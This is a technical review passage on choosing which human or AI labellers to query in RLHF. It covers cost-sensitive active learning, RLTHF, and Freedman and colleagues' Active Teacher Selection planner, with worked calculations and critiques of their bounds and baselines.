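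Their measure of an example's value, V, is high when the current classifier is unsure about the example and its close neighbours. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, set out the three rules that Donmez and Carbonell built on it:

- For labellers who don't always respond, the rule maximises V times the probability of a response, divided by the money already spent on trying to label that example.
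- For labellers who make mistakes, it maximises V times the probability of a correct label, divided by the price.
- For labellers with different prices, it maximises V minus the price.

The second rule overvalues unreliable labellers, although it resembles information per unit of cost. A labeller who tosses a coin is right half the time on a two-way question, so under this rule that labeller has half the value of a perfect one, even though the coin toss is worthless. For the worker and the expert at a gap of 1, the rule compares accuracies of 62% and 88%, which would justify paying the expert no more than about $1.40. By the information formula, the expert is worth $7.10.

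The third rule ignores accuracy, so it picks the cheapest labeller for any given example. Dividing by the price only ranks the labellers, while subtracting it also shows when no label is worth buying, because the difference is then negative for every labeller. This works only if the developers express V in the same units as the price.

Wray and Zilberstein compared the earlier rules with their own planner, which tracks how many of its labels so far are likely to be correct. They used two public datasets, one for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and one for detecting spam. In the original scenarios, a normal labeller charged 0.5 and a flawed or differently priced one charged 0.125. The planner did at least as well as the earlier rules.

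They then tried an extreme case with three labellers. One always responded, was always right and charged 1. The other two charged 0.01. One of these responded half the time and was right 1% of the time, while the other responded 1% of the time and was right half the time. The earlier rules chose the bad labellers, and the planner chose the good one. The second rule, for example, scores the labeller who is right half the time at 0.5/0.01, or 50 times the score of the perfect one. The comparison is harsh on Donmez and Carbonell, who designed each rule for a single kind of flaw, but it shows that a low price can dominate a ratio whose numerator overstates the answer's value.

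*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) counts only the questions put to the more expensive teacher, instead of putting a price on each answer. In its example, a physician labels medical images accurately at high cost, and a resident labels them cheaply with some mistakes. The algorithm aims to ask the physician as few questions as possible while learning a classifier whose error, measured against the physician's labels, is within a chosen margin of the best achievable.

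The algorithm keeps a set of classifiers, any of which could still be the best. If they all agree on an image, the algorithm infers the label without asking anyone. If they disagree, a separate difference classifier predicts whether the resident's label would differ from the physician's. The algorithm asks the physician if the difference classifier predicts a difference, and otherwise asks the resident.

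A false alarm from the difference classifier wastes the physician's time, but a missed difference puts the resident's mistake into the training data. Such mistakes can follow a pattern, so more data doesn't average them out. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a strict limit on missed differences and minimise referrals to the physician within that limit. They also train the difference classifier only on images about which the remaining classifiers disagree, which reduces the number of images that both the resident and the physician have to label.

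They prove that the final classifier meets the target with high probability if some difference classifier can stay within the limit. The savings are large when the two labellers differ on only a small part of the disputed images and the difference classifier can recognise that part. In one idealised case with linear classifiers, the number of questions to the physician falls by a factor of up to about the square root of the number of dimensions, or roughly ten with 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the worst case, the bound is no better than for asking the physician alone.

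If the resident errs mainly on borderline images, the savings come early, and the physician has to answer most of the later questions. This is because a classifier's last errors are about which side of a boundary an image belongs on, where accuracy matters most. Barnett and colleagues' restaurant system instead moved towards noisier teachers in its later questions, because it was then learning the sizes of gaps.

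Zhang and Chaudhuri designed their method for biased labellers, and they acknowledge that it does less well when the cheap labels are random corruptions of the expert's. No difference classifier can predict which pairs a careless worker will get wrong by chance, so the method would send too many questions to the expert. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the requirement for a good difference classifier. Its algorithm works with randomly corrupted labels and doesn't require the cheap labeller's accuracy in advance, because it uses some of its questions to check that accuracy.

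These cost-sensitive methods need changes before they suit RLHF. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that the methods assume one correct label per example and treat all disagreement as noise. The methods also aim for correct labels, which give the order of two items but not the size of the gap between them.

### Choosing between an AI judge and a person

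The cheapest teacher is now often a language model that compares two answers. Its first label may cost so little that it gives far more information per dollar than any person's. Asking the same model again adds much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. A project that already has AI labels therefore usually has to decide which of them to supplement with human labels.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, make this decision with a reward model:

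1. A language model labels every pair, following a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. The system trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, it calculates how far the reward model scores the labelled winner above the loser.
3. It sorts the pairs by this lead. A large positive lead means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, so the system trusts it. A strongly negative lead means that the label goes against the pattern, so the system reverses it without asking anyone.
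4. People label pairs with low leads, starting at the edge of the group that the system reversed.
5. The system trains a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and repeats the process.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, and TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. They report that it matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the fully human-labelled data.

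Corrections by people can explain only part of this result. Suppose an AI judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs. If people relabel a random 6% of pairs, they correct a quarter of those, and agreement rises to 76.5%. Even a perfect router, which sent people only the judge's mistakes, would raise it only to 81%. If people relabel 7% of pairs, corrections alone could reach full agreement only if the judge was already right on the other 93%. The rest of the improvement has to come from reversing labels and from retraining, which applies what was learned from each human answer to similar pairs. A comparison with random routing, using the same retraining, is therefore needed to measure how much choosing the right pairs adds beyond the benefit of having any human labels.

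The method works poorly when a bias runs through all of the judge's labels. If the judge favours long answers, the reward model learns to favour them too. Pairs in which the judge wrongly chose the longer answer then get a large lead and count as trusted. If the judge correctly chose a shorter answer, the lead may be negative enough for the system to reverse the label. To guard against serious misalignment, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted pairs, less than 0.1% of the dataset. With 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. If a bias had made 2% of the trusted labels wrong, the checks would find about two of them, too few to tell a pattern from ordinary disagreement. Zhang and Chaudhuri's method strictly limits missed differences of this kind.

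A simpler router needs only a score for each AI label. In *AuditoryHuM* (2026), a model labelled recordings of everyday scenes, and a second model scored how well each label matched its sound. One person then relabelled the recordings with the lowest scores. The match score began to level off after 200 recordings, or 4% of the dataset. Relabelling these took 1.1 hours, against a projected 28.2 hours for the whole set. The levelling-off suggests that further relabelling would have improved the score little. But the other 96% of the labels may not have been as good as a person's, since a wrong label can get a high score.

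*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI, 2025) used human labels to decide which pairs AI judges should label. People first labelled a small set of pairs carefully, using search engines and other tools. The researchers then tested a reward model on this set and searched for similar unlabelled pairs, eight for each pair the model got wrong but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers combined each model's repeated answers before combining results across models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias, though this helps only to the extent that the models don't share it.

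Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs. An automatic second stage extended the collection, and the researchers kept 26 million pairs in total. An 8-billion-parameter reward model they trained on this data averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 70.4 and 70.8 as judges. The reward model's advantage reflects the amount of data and the filtering as well as the human labels, so it doesn't show how much a human answer is worth. But the researchers report that testing parts of the process separately confirmed that human annotation was important.

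## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Dividing the information in an answer by its price shows which answer is the best value, but not when to stop asking. Each question also takes up a step that the system could have spent acting on what it already knew. In a hidden utility bandit, the system chooses between asking and acting at every step, and both count towards the same total.

### The parts of a hidden utility bandit

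Freedman and colleagues build the problem from seven parts. The table lists them with their values in the conference example.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The things that have worth | Application, benchmark and theory papers |
| Utilities | A number for each item, within a known range | 8, 5 and 1 |
| Arms | Actions that each produce a random item, with fixed probabilities | ICLR, ICML and AAAI |
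| Teachers | Sources of comparisons, each with its own β | Professors with β = 0, 0.01 and 50 |
| Costs | Each teacher's fee for an answer | 0 for all three |
| Query profile | How likely each pair of items is to come up in a question | Pairs drawn at random |
| Discount factor (γ) | The share of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later | 0.99 |

The system is given everything in the table except the utilities and the arms' probabilities. A pull reveals the item but not its utility. When the system asks a teacher, it pays the fee and sees both a pair drawn from the query profile and the teacher's choice. It acts to maximize the expected value of u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …, where uₜ is the utility from a pull at step t, or minus the fee if the system asks a question at that step.

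A more accurate belief helps here only if it leads the system to pull better arms, because accuracy isn't itself part of the goal. Barnett and colleagues' greedy rule, by contrast, is meant to reduce the error of the belief.

The system needs both pulls and professors' answers to find the best conference, because pulls are evidence only of what each conference publishes, and the answers are evidence only of what the papers are worth.

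The next table shows what each conference publishes and the average utility of its papers. The last column gives the averages if application papers were worth 6 instead of 8.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average utility | Average if application papers are worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

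The best conference switches from ICLR to ICML at an application utility of about 6.33, although the order of the three kinds stays the same. The earlier change to the value of benchmark papers had the same effect.

### When a question pays

The calculations in this part use the numbers of the conference example, but they are illustrations and do not come from Freedman and colleagues.

With a discount factor of 0.99, one unit of utility a day forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 units now, if it starts today and 99 if it starts tomorrow. Suppose one of the top two conferences averages 6.6 units and the other 5.6, and the system hasn't learned which is which. If it settles on the wrong one from tomorrow onwards, it loses 99 units, whereas if it asks a question today, it gives up one recommendation worth about 6 units on average.

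Asking therefore has to raise the chance of the right choice by about 6/99, or 6 percentage points. If the system starts at 50%, a source that identifies the better conference 56% of the time would roughly break even.

The required rise depends heavily on the discount factor, because a low factor leaves little future in which to use the answer:

| γ | Future value of the right choice | Rise needed, starting from 50% |
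|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 68 points, which is impossible |
| 0.95 | 19 | 32 points |
| 0.99 | 99 | 6 points |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.6 points |

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what counts as zero utility. Subtracting 5 from every utility would leave the teachers' answers and the differences between conferences unchanged. But the top two conferences would then average 1.6 and 0.6, so asking a question would give up only about 1 unit and would need to raise the chance of the right choice by only about 1 percentage point. Comparisons can't determine where zero lies, so developers have to decide what a step without action is worth. In the conference example, a day spent asking a professor counts as slightly worse than a day spent reading a theory paper.

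Early questions tend to be worth far more than late ones. Suppose the system knows what each conference publishes but considers every utility from 0 to 10 equally likely for each kind of paper. Every conference then has an expected utility of 5. After the professor with β = 50 answers one question about a random pair, the system can choose a conference with an expected utility of 6, averaged over the possible pairs and answers. The net gain is 99 × 6 − 100 × 5 = 94. Learning the complete order would raise the expected utility only to 6.5.

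Suppose the system has learned everything except whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, and considers both equally likely. Without asking, ICLR is the better choice, with an average of 5.8 against 5.4 for ICML. Knowing the answer would raise the average to 5.9. If one question settled the matter, asking would bring a net gain of about 4. If it took two, the system would lose by asking.

None of the three professors can settle in one answer whether application papers are worth 8 or 6. The professor with β = 50 prefers them to benchmark papers in both cases. The professor with β = 0.01 prefers them 50.75% of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.25% of the time if they are worth 6. Learning the size of the gap in value between the two kinds of paper from this noisy professor's answers would be far too slow to justify even one day without a paper, so the best policy at this point is to recommend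 ICLR and stop asking.

A system also can't judge each question in isolation. Suppose one conference is worth 6.6 and another 3.2, the system is 80% sure which is better, and each answer points to the better one 75% of the time. A single answer can't change the recommendation, because the system's view would still be 57% likely to be right after an answer that contradicted it. Asking one question and then acting would therefore lose about 6 units. But two answers against the system's view would change the recommendation. A plan that asks once, and asks again only if the first answer contradicts the system's view, gains about 13 units over not asking. A system that looked only one question ahead and counted only the reward would miss this plan.

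### How ATS plans

Active Teacher Selection (ATS) looks for such plans by turning the bandit into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decision-making when the state of the world can't be observed directly. Each action brings a reward, may change the state, and produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. The decision-maker uses the observations to update a belief about the state, and its policy assigns an action to each possible belief.

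In the POMDP for hidden utility bandits, the state consists of the utilities and the arms' probabilities, and each action is pulling an arm or asking a teacher. Pulling an arm lets the agent observe an item, and the reward is the arm's average utility. Asking a teacher lets the agent observe a pair of items and the teacher's choice between them, and the reward is the negative of the teacher's fee. A POMDP can model hidden utilities because its policy depends only on past actions and observations, so the agent can act without observing the rewards.

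A hidden utility bandit is simpler than most POMDPs because its state never changes. Its teachers are also simple, since they answer when asked and follow a fixed formula. Freedman and colleagues contrast this with an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both choose actions to achieve the person's goals. Such games allow the person to teach strategically, but they are far harder to solve.

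Planning is hard even in a small problem, where updating the belief is easy. Each of the three conferences can produce any of three kinds of paper, and a question to any of the three professors can have any of six results (three pairs with two answers each). That makes 27 combinations of move and result for a single day, so an exact plan for ten days would have to account for about 200 trillion sequences.

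ATS samples these futures with a planner called POMCPOW, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, designed it for problems such as robot navigation. Before each real move, the planner builds a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

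1. It draws a possible world from its belief, meaning a complete set of utilities and arm probabilities, and treats that world as true for one simulation.
2. It chooses a simulated move by adding a bonus to each move's average result so far and taking the highest total. The bonus is c√(log N/n), where N counts the visits to this point in the tree, n counts the times the planner has tried the move there, and c sets how much it explores.
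3. It generates a paper or a professor's answer as the sampled world would, and follows the matching branch. A limit on new branches, which grows slowly with the number of visits, makes the simulations return to the same branches often enough to produce useful averages.
4. When it reaches a new branch, it estimates the remaining reward with a rollout, which continues the simulation under a simple fixed policy.
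5. It adds up the discounted rewards and updates the average of every move along the path.

After many simulations, ATS makes the move with the highest average. It then updates its belief with the real observation and plans again.

Each branch of the tree holds a set of possible worlds, weighted by how well they predict the observations that lead to that branch. A branch needs several worlds to represent the uncertainty that will remain when the planner reaches it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a related planner without weights fails when observations are continuous measurements. No exact measurement occurs twice, so each branch ends up with only one world, and the planner chooses actions as if all uncertainty will be gone after its next move.

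In the conference example, a planner with this fault would never ask a professor. It would plan as if it were going to learn all the utilities by tomorrow whatever it did today, so it would take today's paper. The fault is less of a danger here than in robotics because the same few papers and answers recur, so even an unweighted planner can collect many worlds on a branch.

Freedman and colleagues also tested general selection, a restricted version of ATS in which the system decides when to ask but gets a random teacher. This reduces the six moves to four and reduces the computation needed for planning. Both versions represent the possible utilities as a grid of values. If the reward model were a neural network, developers would have to replace the exact belief with an approximation, such as a group of separately trained networks. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a significant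 engineering challenge.

### Estimating what happens after the tree ends

Freedman and colleagues compared three rollout policies for ATS. The first picks any move at random, including questions. The second picks random arms and never asks. The third, "best arm", always pulls the arm with the highest expected utility under the current belief. In the conference problem, ATS earned the most with best-arm rollouts, averaged over 25 runs on each of 20 versions with different utilities and conferences.

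They explain that a system trying to maximise utility will mostly pull the arm it thinks best, so these rollouts come closest to what it will actually do. In the example, when the professors charge nothing, random moves earn an average of 2.6 a day, random arms earn 5.1, and the best arm earns 6.6. Over an unlimited future with a discount factor of 0.99, these come to about 257, 513 and 660.

A random rollout also obscures the benefit of asking because it picks arms the same way whether or not the system has just learned which one is best. An answer can therefore improve the estimate only through moves still inside the tree. A best-arm rollout does better after a useful answer, if the belief it uses includes the simulated answers. It still underestimates some branches because it assumes the system will never ask again, although another question might lead to a better arm.

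### Exploring for a fixed time

Freedman and colleagues also describe a naive method that separates learning from acting. For a set number of steps, T, it tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to pull a random arm or ask a teacher. It then estimates the arms' probabilities from the items it has seen, and each item's utility from how often one chosen teacher preferred it. For the rest of the task, it pulls the arm with the highest estimated utility. Freedman and colleagues chose this design to resemble the fixed schedule that much RLHF follows.

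To get from preferences to utilities, the method solves the choice formula for the gap:

Δ = (1/β) × ln(P/(1 − P))

Here P is the share of comparisons in which the teacher preferred the first item. The formula is exact if P is exact, but small errors in P become large errors in Δ when β is small. If T = 100, the system asks about 50 questions, or 17 per pair. Suppose a teacher with β = 0.01 prefers application papers in 10 of 17 comparisons. The estimated gap is 100 × ln(10/7), or about 36, although the true gap is 3. A teacher with β = 50 would prefer them in all 17, and the estimated gap would be infinite. The published pseudocode makes the problem worse because it draws the teacher at random for each question and uses only the chosen teacher's answers in the estimate. This leaves about six answers per pair.

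Freedman and colleagues prove that the estimates become exact as T grows without limit. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so the method sets the bottom of the scale by giving the worst item the lowest utility in the known range. If that range starts at 0 but the worst item is worth 1, all the estimates will be 1 too low, however long the system explores, though this doesn't change which arm looks best.

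A long exploration period loses a lot of value even if the method then chooses perfectly. In the conference example, exploring earns about 2.6 a day on average, while recommending ICLR earns 6.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, exploring for 50 days loses 24% of the value that a system could earn if it knew the best conference from the start. The loss is 39% for 100 days and 53% for 200. A short period loses less but makes a wrong choice more likely, and the system can't correct it later because it stops learning after T steps.

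ATS does not require T or the teacher to be fixed in advance. It can ask often at first, stop when an answer is worth less than the cost of asking, and start again if new observations make the choice of arm uncertain. But it has its own settings, including the number of simulations, the depth of the tree, the limits on new branches and the bonus c. Sunberg and Kochenderfer describe these settings as specific to each problem.

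### What happens when teachers charge

Freedman and colleagues tested how fees affect ATS by setting the three professors' fees at 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying them all by a factor that they varied. As the factor rose, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to identify the best conference, and earned slightly less total reward. The results were again averages over 25 runs on each of 20 versions of the conference problem.

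The break-even calculation predicts the direction of these effects. If the paper lists the fees in the same order as the professors, the accurate professor charges 3. Adding this fee to the lost recommendation raises the required improvement from about 6 percentage points to about 9, or to about 21 if the fee is five times as large. The first few questions can still easily produce that much improvement because they are worth so much more than later ones, which may be why the total reward fell only slightly.

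This experiment tests whether ATS asks less when asking costs more. It is a poor test of whether ATS can weigh a teacher's price against accuracy, because the cheaper professors (β = 0 and β = 0.01) give answers that carry little or no information. A system could do well by asking only the accurate professor, whenever the answer is worth the fee. A better test would include a cheap teacher who is right 70% or 80% of the time on typical pairs, and report how often ATS asks each teacher as the fees change.

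The paper also lists the fees as −1, −2 and −3, but its reward function subtracts the fee, which, read literally, would reward the system for asking. The 2023 preprint, *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds the negative fees to the reward, so they reduce it. The system asked fewer questions at higher fees, which suggests that fees reduced the reward in the paper's experiment too, and that the mismatch is only in the notation.

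### What the convergence guarantee covers

Freedman and colleagues state that ATS's choice converges to the Bayes-optimal move as the number of simulations before each move grows without limit. The Bayes-optimal move has the highest expected total reward given the system's current belief, taking into account everything the system might learn later. They say ATS inherits this guarantee from POMCPOW.

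These planners have weaker support in the literature than that suggests. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that the faulty planner, the one without weights, converges to a policy that ignores the value of information. Two years later, Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, wrote that planners using weighted observations still had no formal justification. They provided one for a simplified algorithm, which some of them later described as too inefficient for practical use.

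That later paper, *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022), proves a more general result for planners that carry a fixed number of weighted worlds through every simulation. POMCPOW instead adds worlds to each branch gradually. The paper also cites Silver and Veness's (2010) claim that POMCPOW's unweighted predecessor converges when states and observations are discrete. The conference problem is discrete, so ATS plausibly converges on it, but this doesn't follow directly from a theorem about POMCPOW.

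Even a perfect planner might never learn the true utilities. Suppose again that one of the top two conferences is worth 6.6 and the other 5.6. Once the system is more than about 93% sure which is better, asking would lose more utility than it was expected to gain, even if the answer settled the matter. The Bayes-optimal policy is then to stop asking, although the system will be wrong in up to 7% of such cases and may stay wrong. Because their system never stops asking, Barnett and colleagues could prove that its belief converges to the truth.

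No comparable guarantee covers a limited number of simulations. Freedman and colleagues say such a bound would be difficult to derive because it has to account for the cost of information and the value of future actions together. They rely on experiments instead. Lim and colleagues do bound the chance of a large error for the planners they study. It is at most on the order of CᴰE, where C is the number of weighted worlds, D is the depth of planning and E shrinks exponentially as C grows. The number of possible states doesn't enter the bound directly, but deeper planning needs more worlds.

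How far ahead a planner looks matters a great deal when rewards lie far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 50 days account for only about 40% of the value of a constant daily reward, and it takes about 460 days to cover 99%. A planner that looked only 20 days ahead and ignored later rewards would ask a question only if it raised the chance of the right choice by at least 35 percentage points, instead of 6, so it would reject many questions that were worth asking.

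### Two bounds on the number of questions

Freedman and colleagues also give two formulas for how many questions a system must ask to learn the utilities, but neither works as published. Both use p, which they define as the accuracy of the least accurate teacher on the hardest pair, and κ, the confidence the system should reach.

The upper bound on the number of questions is t ≤ r(1 − p)/(pκ), where r is the number of correct answers the system needs. Requiring more confidence raises κ, which lowers the bound. If the teachers are perfect (p = 1), the bound is zero, so the system would supposedly learn everything without asking a question.

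The expression r(1 − p)/p is the average number of wrong answers a system receives before it has r correct ones. The proof applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, but requires that the chance of exactly t wrong answers be at least κ. It should require that the chance of t or more wrong answers be at most 1 − κ. With that change, and the r correct answers included, the bound becomes r + r(1 − p)/(p(1 − κ)). The table compares the formulas for r = 30 and p = 0.75. The last column is the approximate number of questions the system would actually need to collect 30 correct answers.

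| Confidence | Published upper bound | Corrected bound | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 90% | 11 | 130 | 45 |
| 99% | 10 | 1,030 | 50 |

The corrected bound is valid but very loose at high confidence. The published bound is below 30 in every row, even though collecting 30 correct answers takes at least 30 questions.

The lower bound is for a simpler goal, receiving at least one correct answer about every pair. For N items, it is t ≥ log(κ/p) × N(N − 1)/(2 log(1 − p)). The proof starts from the condition (1 − p)ᵗp ≥ κ, takes logarithms and divides by log(1 − p). Because 1 − p is less than one, its logarithm is negative, so dividing by it should reverse the inequality. The proof does not reverse it, and so presents a maximum as a minimum.

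The starting condition is also wrong, because (1 − p)ᵗp is the chance of exactly t wrong answers followed by a correct one. With three items, p = 0.75 and a confidence κ of 90%, the formula gives a minimum of −0.4 questions. The chance of at least one correct answer in t attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, so one pair needs at least log(1 − κ)/log(1 − p) questions. Here that is 1.7, which rounds up to two. Being 90% sure of a correct answer about all three pairs takes three questions per pair.

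Even the corrected formula does not give the minimum number of queries needed to learn the utilities. A system doesn't have to ask about every pair, since it can work out the utility gap between A and C from the gaps between A and B and between B and C. One correct answer about a pair also isn't enough, because the system can't tell which of the answers it receives are correct.

The definition of p causes a further problem. Freedman and colleagues say that their bounds are informative only if p is above 0.5. Because p is a minimum, this requires every teacher to have a positive β and every pair of items to differ in utility. They say that one such teacher and one such pair are enough. In their own conference example, one professor guesses, so p is 0.5 however accurate the others are. If all the professors guessed, p would still be 0.5, and the upper bound on the number of questions would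 be r/κ, which is finite even though the system could never learn anything.

Basing the bound on the worst teacher also makes little sense when the system can choose whom to ask. If one teacher guesses and another is right 90% of the time on the hardest pair, a system with this information can ignore the guesser, so its bound should use the 90%. ATS doesn't use either formula to choose its actions, so these errors don't affect the algorithm or its measured results.

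## Active selection against uniform and fixed querying

The evidence for ATS is mainly experimental. Freedman and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on two simulated tasks, recommending conferences and testing vaccines. ATS earned the most reward of any method on the conference task, but on the vaccine task it earned slightly less than a policy that never queries a teacher.

### Recommending conferences

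Freedman and colleagues made 20 versions of the conference problem, each with its own utilities for the three kinds of paper and its own mix of papers at each conference. They ran each method 25 times on each version, for 1,000 steps per run, with a discount factor of 0.99. All 500 runs per method used the same professors as teachers, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50 and no fees.

| Method | When it asks | Whom it asks |
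|---|---|---|
| ATS | Decides at each step | Decides at each step |
| ATS with a random teacher | Decides at each step | A professor picked at random |
| Naive, with T = 50, 100 or 200 | On a coin toss for the first T steps, then never | The professor with β = 0.01 |
| Random play | On about half of all steps | A professor picked at random |
| Random conferences | Never | Nobody |

ATS earned the highest average discounted reward. It asked less often at the start than the naive methods but kept asking occasionally until the end. After 1,000 steps, its estimates of the papers' utilities and of each conference's average utility were also much more accurate than those of the naive methods or ATS with a random teacher. The researchers show the rewards as curves and don't quantify the lead.

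The naive methods came closer to ATS in how often they recommended the best conference. The versions with T = 100 and T = 200 recommended it about as often as ATS, but earned less because they explored for so long. Freedman and colleagues say that ATS and all three naive methods chose the best conference about three times as often as random play and about twice as often as random conferences. Random play chooses it on one step in six and random conferences on one in three, so these ratios imply a rate between 50% and 67%.

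ATS with a random teacher did much worse. It recommended all three conferences about equally often, typically failed to identify the best one, and earned less than ordinary ATS throughout.

Freedman and colleagues count ATS's late questions as an advantage because the answers could still improve its estimates. But each question takes the place of a recommendation worth about 6 units, and late answers rarely change which conference looks best. In the main example, the best policy stops asking once the order of the papers is known. Some of the late questions may be mistakes caused by running too few simulations in the planner.

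### Separating when from whom

Freedman and colleagues attribute ATS's lead over the naive methods to choosing when to ask, and its lead over the random-teacher version to choosing whom to ask. But the naive methods also rely on a far less accurate professor than the best one available to ATS, estimate utilities with a cruder formula, and don't plan ahead. Any of these differences could have produced ATS's lead over them.

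The random-teacher version also decides when to ask, yet it was worse than the naive methods at finding the best conference. This suggests that good timing alone is not enough to beat them. Isolating the value of timing would require comparing ATS with a method that asks on a fixed schedule but has the same belief update and the same access to the accurate professor.

Both versions of ATS use the same planner and choose when to ask, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing the teacher. The comparison fully isolates that effect only if the random-teacher version had access to the identity of the professor who gave each answer.

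### How much the naive methods could learn

Freedman and colleagues had the naive methods query the "intermediate" of three teachers, whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. With a β of 0.01, this teacher is hardly better than the one with a β of 0, who guesses at random.

The resulting estimates should be poor, according to the information formula, because their errors are much larger than the true utilities, which run from 1 to 8 in the main example. At β = 0.01, the standard error of an estimated gap is about 200/√n after n answers about a pair. If every question goes to this professor, the errors for T = 50, 100 and 200 are about 69, 49 and 35 points. If the professor answers only a third of the questions, as in the published pseudocode, they rise to about 120, 85 and 60.

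The pseudocode then multiplies each gap by the ratio of the utility range's upper limit to its width, but this rescaling doesn't help. If the range starts at zero, the multiplier is 1.

A method that made no queries and guessed 5 for every kind of paper would do far better on this measure. The true values are 8, 5 and 1, so its estimates would be 5 points away in straight-line distance. A system given only the order of the values, and starting with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, would be 1.6 points away. ATS keeps its belief within the known range, while the naive formula can produce a gap of any size. Much of ATS's advantage in accuracy over the naive methods could therefore come from the range rather than from its choice of teachers.

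The naive methods' success at finding the best conference is harder to explain. The largest gap in the main example is 7, between application and theory papers. With T = 200, a naive method gets about 33 answers about this pair if all its questions go to the chosen professor, and the majority of those answers favours application papers only 58% of the time. By a rough calculation for this example, the method has about a 40% chance of settling on the best conference, compared with 33% for a random choice, but the reported rate was about twice that of random conferences.

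One possible explanation is that the code pooled the answers of all three professors. The better paper would then win about 67% of comparisons, enough to reveal the order of most pairs. The formula would still turn that share into a gap of about 70 for every pair, so the utility estimates would remain very inaccurate. The 2023 preprint by Freedman and colleagues gives the same settings, and readers can't check this guess against the code because both versions of the paper redact the account name in the link.

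The naive formula may also explain the choice of professor, since it breaks down on the β = 50 professor's unanimous answers. Any method with a bounded belief could use those answers, whatever its schedule, so the weakness comes from the formula, not from asking at fixed times.

### Selecting a teacher and weighting the answer

A system can use differences between teachers without choosing among them, by letting any teacher answer and weighting each answer by that teacher's β. In a Bayesian system, this only means using the β of the teacher who answered in each update.

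The example of the three professors shows how much each step helps. Suppose the system thinks two papers are equally likely to be the better one, and the gap between them is large enough that the professor with β = 50 never errs.

| What the system can do | Average information about the order, per answer |
|---|---|
| Get a random professor, without knowing which one answered | 0.08 bits |
| Get a random professor and know which one answered | 0.33 bits |
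| Choose the accurate professor | 1 bit |

A system that doesn't know who gave each answer can only treat the pool as one source that is right about 67% of the time. If it does know, it learns almost everything from one answer in three and almost nothing from the rest. In this pool, weighting answers by who gave them makes each question four times as informative, and asking only the professor triples that.

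Going by the published model, ATS with a random teacher apparently could not weight the answers it received in this way. It observes the two items and which one was preferred, but not who preferred it. It has a single action for asking, β^g, and Freedman and colleagues don't say what reliability the system assigned to that action.

Missing names alone shouldn't have prevented the system from learning. With about 33 answers per pair, the majority of the mixed pool would be right about 98% of the time, and the system had 1,000 steps in which to collect them. A badly chosen β could have prevented it. If the system used the average of the three β values, 16.7, it would treat teachers as so reliable that they would almost never pick a paper that was worse by a full point. When a third of the answers favored the worse paper, the system would therefore estimate a gap of only 0.04 between the two.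 It would then rate all papers, and so all conferences, about the same.

That error would explain the equal use of the three conferences. So would a planner that rarely asked, because a single answer worth 0.08 bits seldom changes the best move. Under either explanation, some of ATS's lead over the random-teacher version comes from how the system handled the answers. If the random-teacher version had taken into account which teacher gave each answer, it might have closed much of the gap.

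### What a fairer baseline would measure

The most useful missing baseline is uniform querying with each answer weighted by its teacher's known β. It would use the same belief update and the same information about the teachers as ATS, and would differ only in not selecting which teacher to ask.

The conference example suggests how well it might do. Suppose the system is given what each conference publishes, queries random pairs until it has determined the order of the three kinds of paper, and then always recommends ICLR. For simplicity, assume that accurate professors never err and the others only guess. Knowing the best conference from the start would be worth 660. The table shows the system's expected value without that knowledge, based on calculations rather than experiments.

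| Whom the system asks | Average number of questions | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the accurate professor | 4.5 | 631 |
| A random professor, with one in three accurate | 13.5 | 579 |
| A random professor, with one in ten accurate | 45 | 440 |

Choosing the professor would raise the reward over weighted uniform querying by about 9% in a pool like the one Freedman and colleagues used, and by about 43% in a pool with one accurate professor in ten. The benefit depends on how many questions the system would otherwise waste on people who know nothing, so an experiment with one fixed pool can't show how large it is in general.

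A second missing baseline always asks the teacher with the highest β. Freedman and colleagues criticise this rule for not weighing an answer's informativeness against its cost, but don't test it. It would be hard to beat here because querying the professors has no cost, and only the one with β = 50 gives answers that are useful within 1,000 steps.

The fixed schedules could also have been shorter. A method that explored for 20 days and put all its questions to the accurate professor would ask about ten, enough to settle the order of the papers about 97% of the time. It would lose about 11% of the achievable reward to exploration, compared with 24% to 53% for the schedules in the experiment. It would sometimes choose badly, because it would have only about ten recommendations from which to learn what the conferences publish, but it would be a much stronger baseline for ATS.

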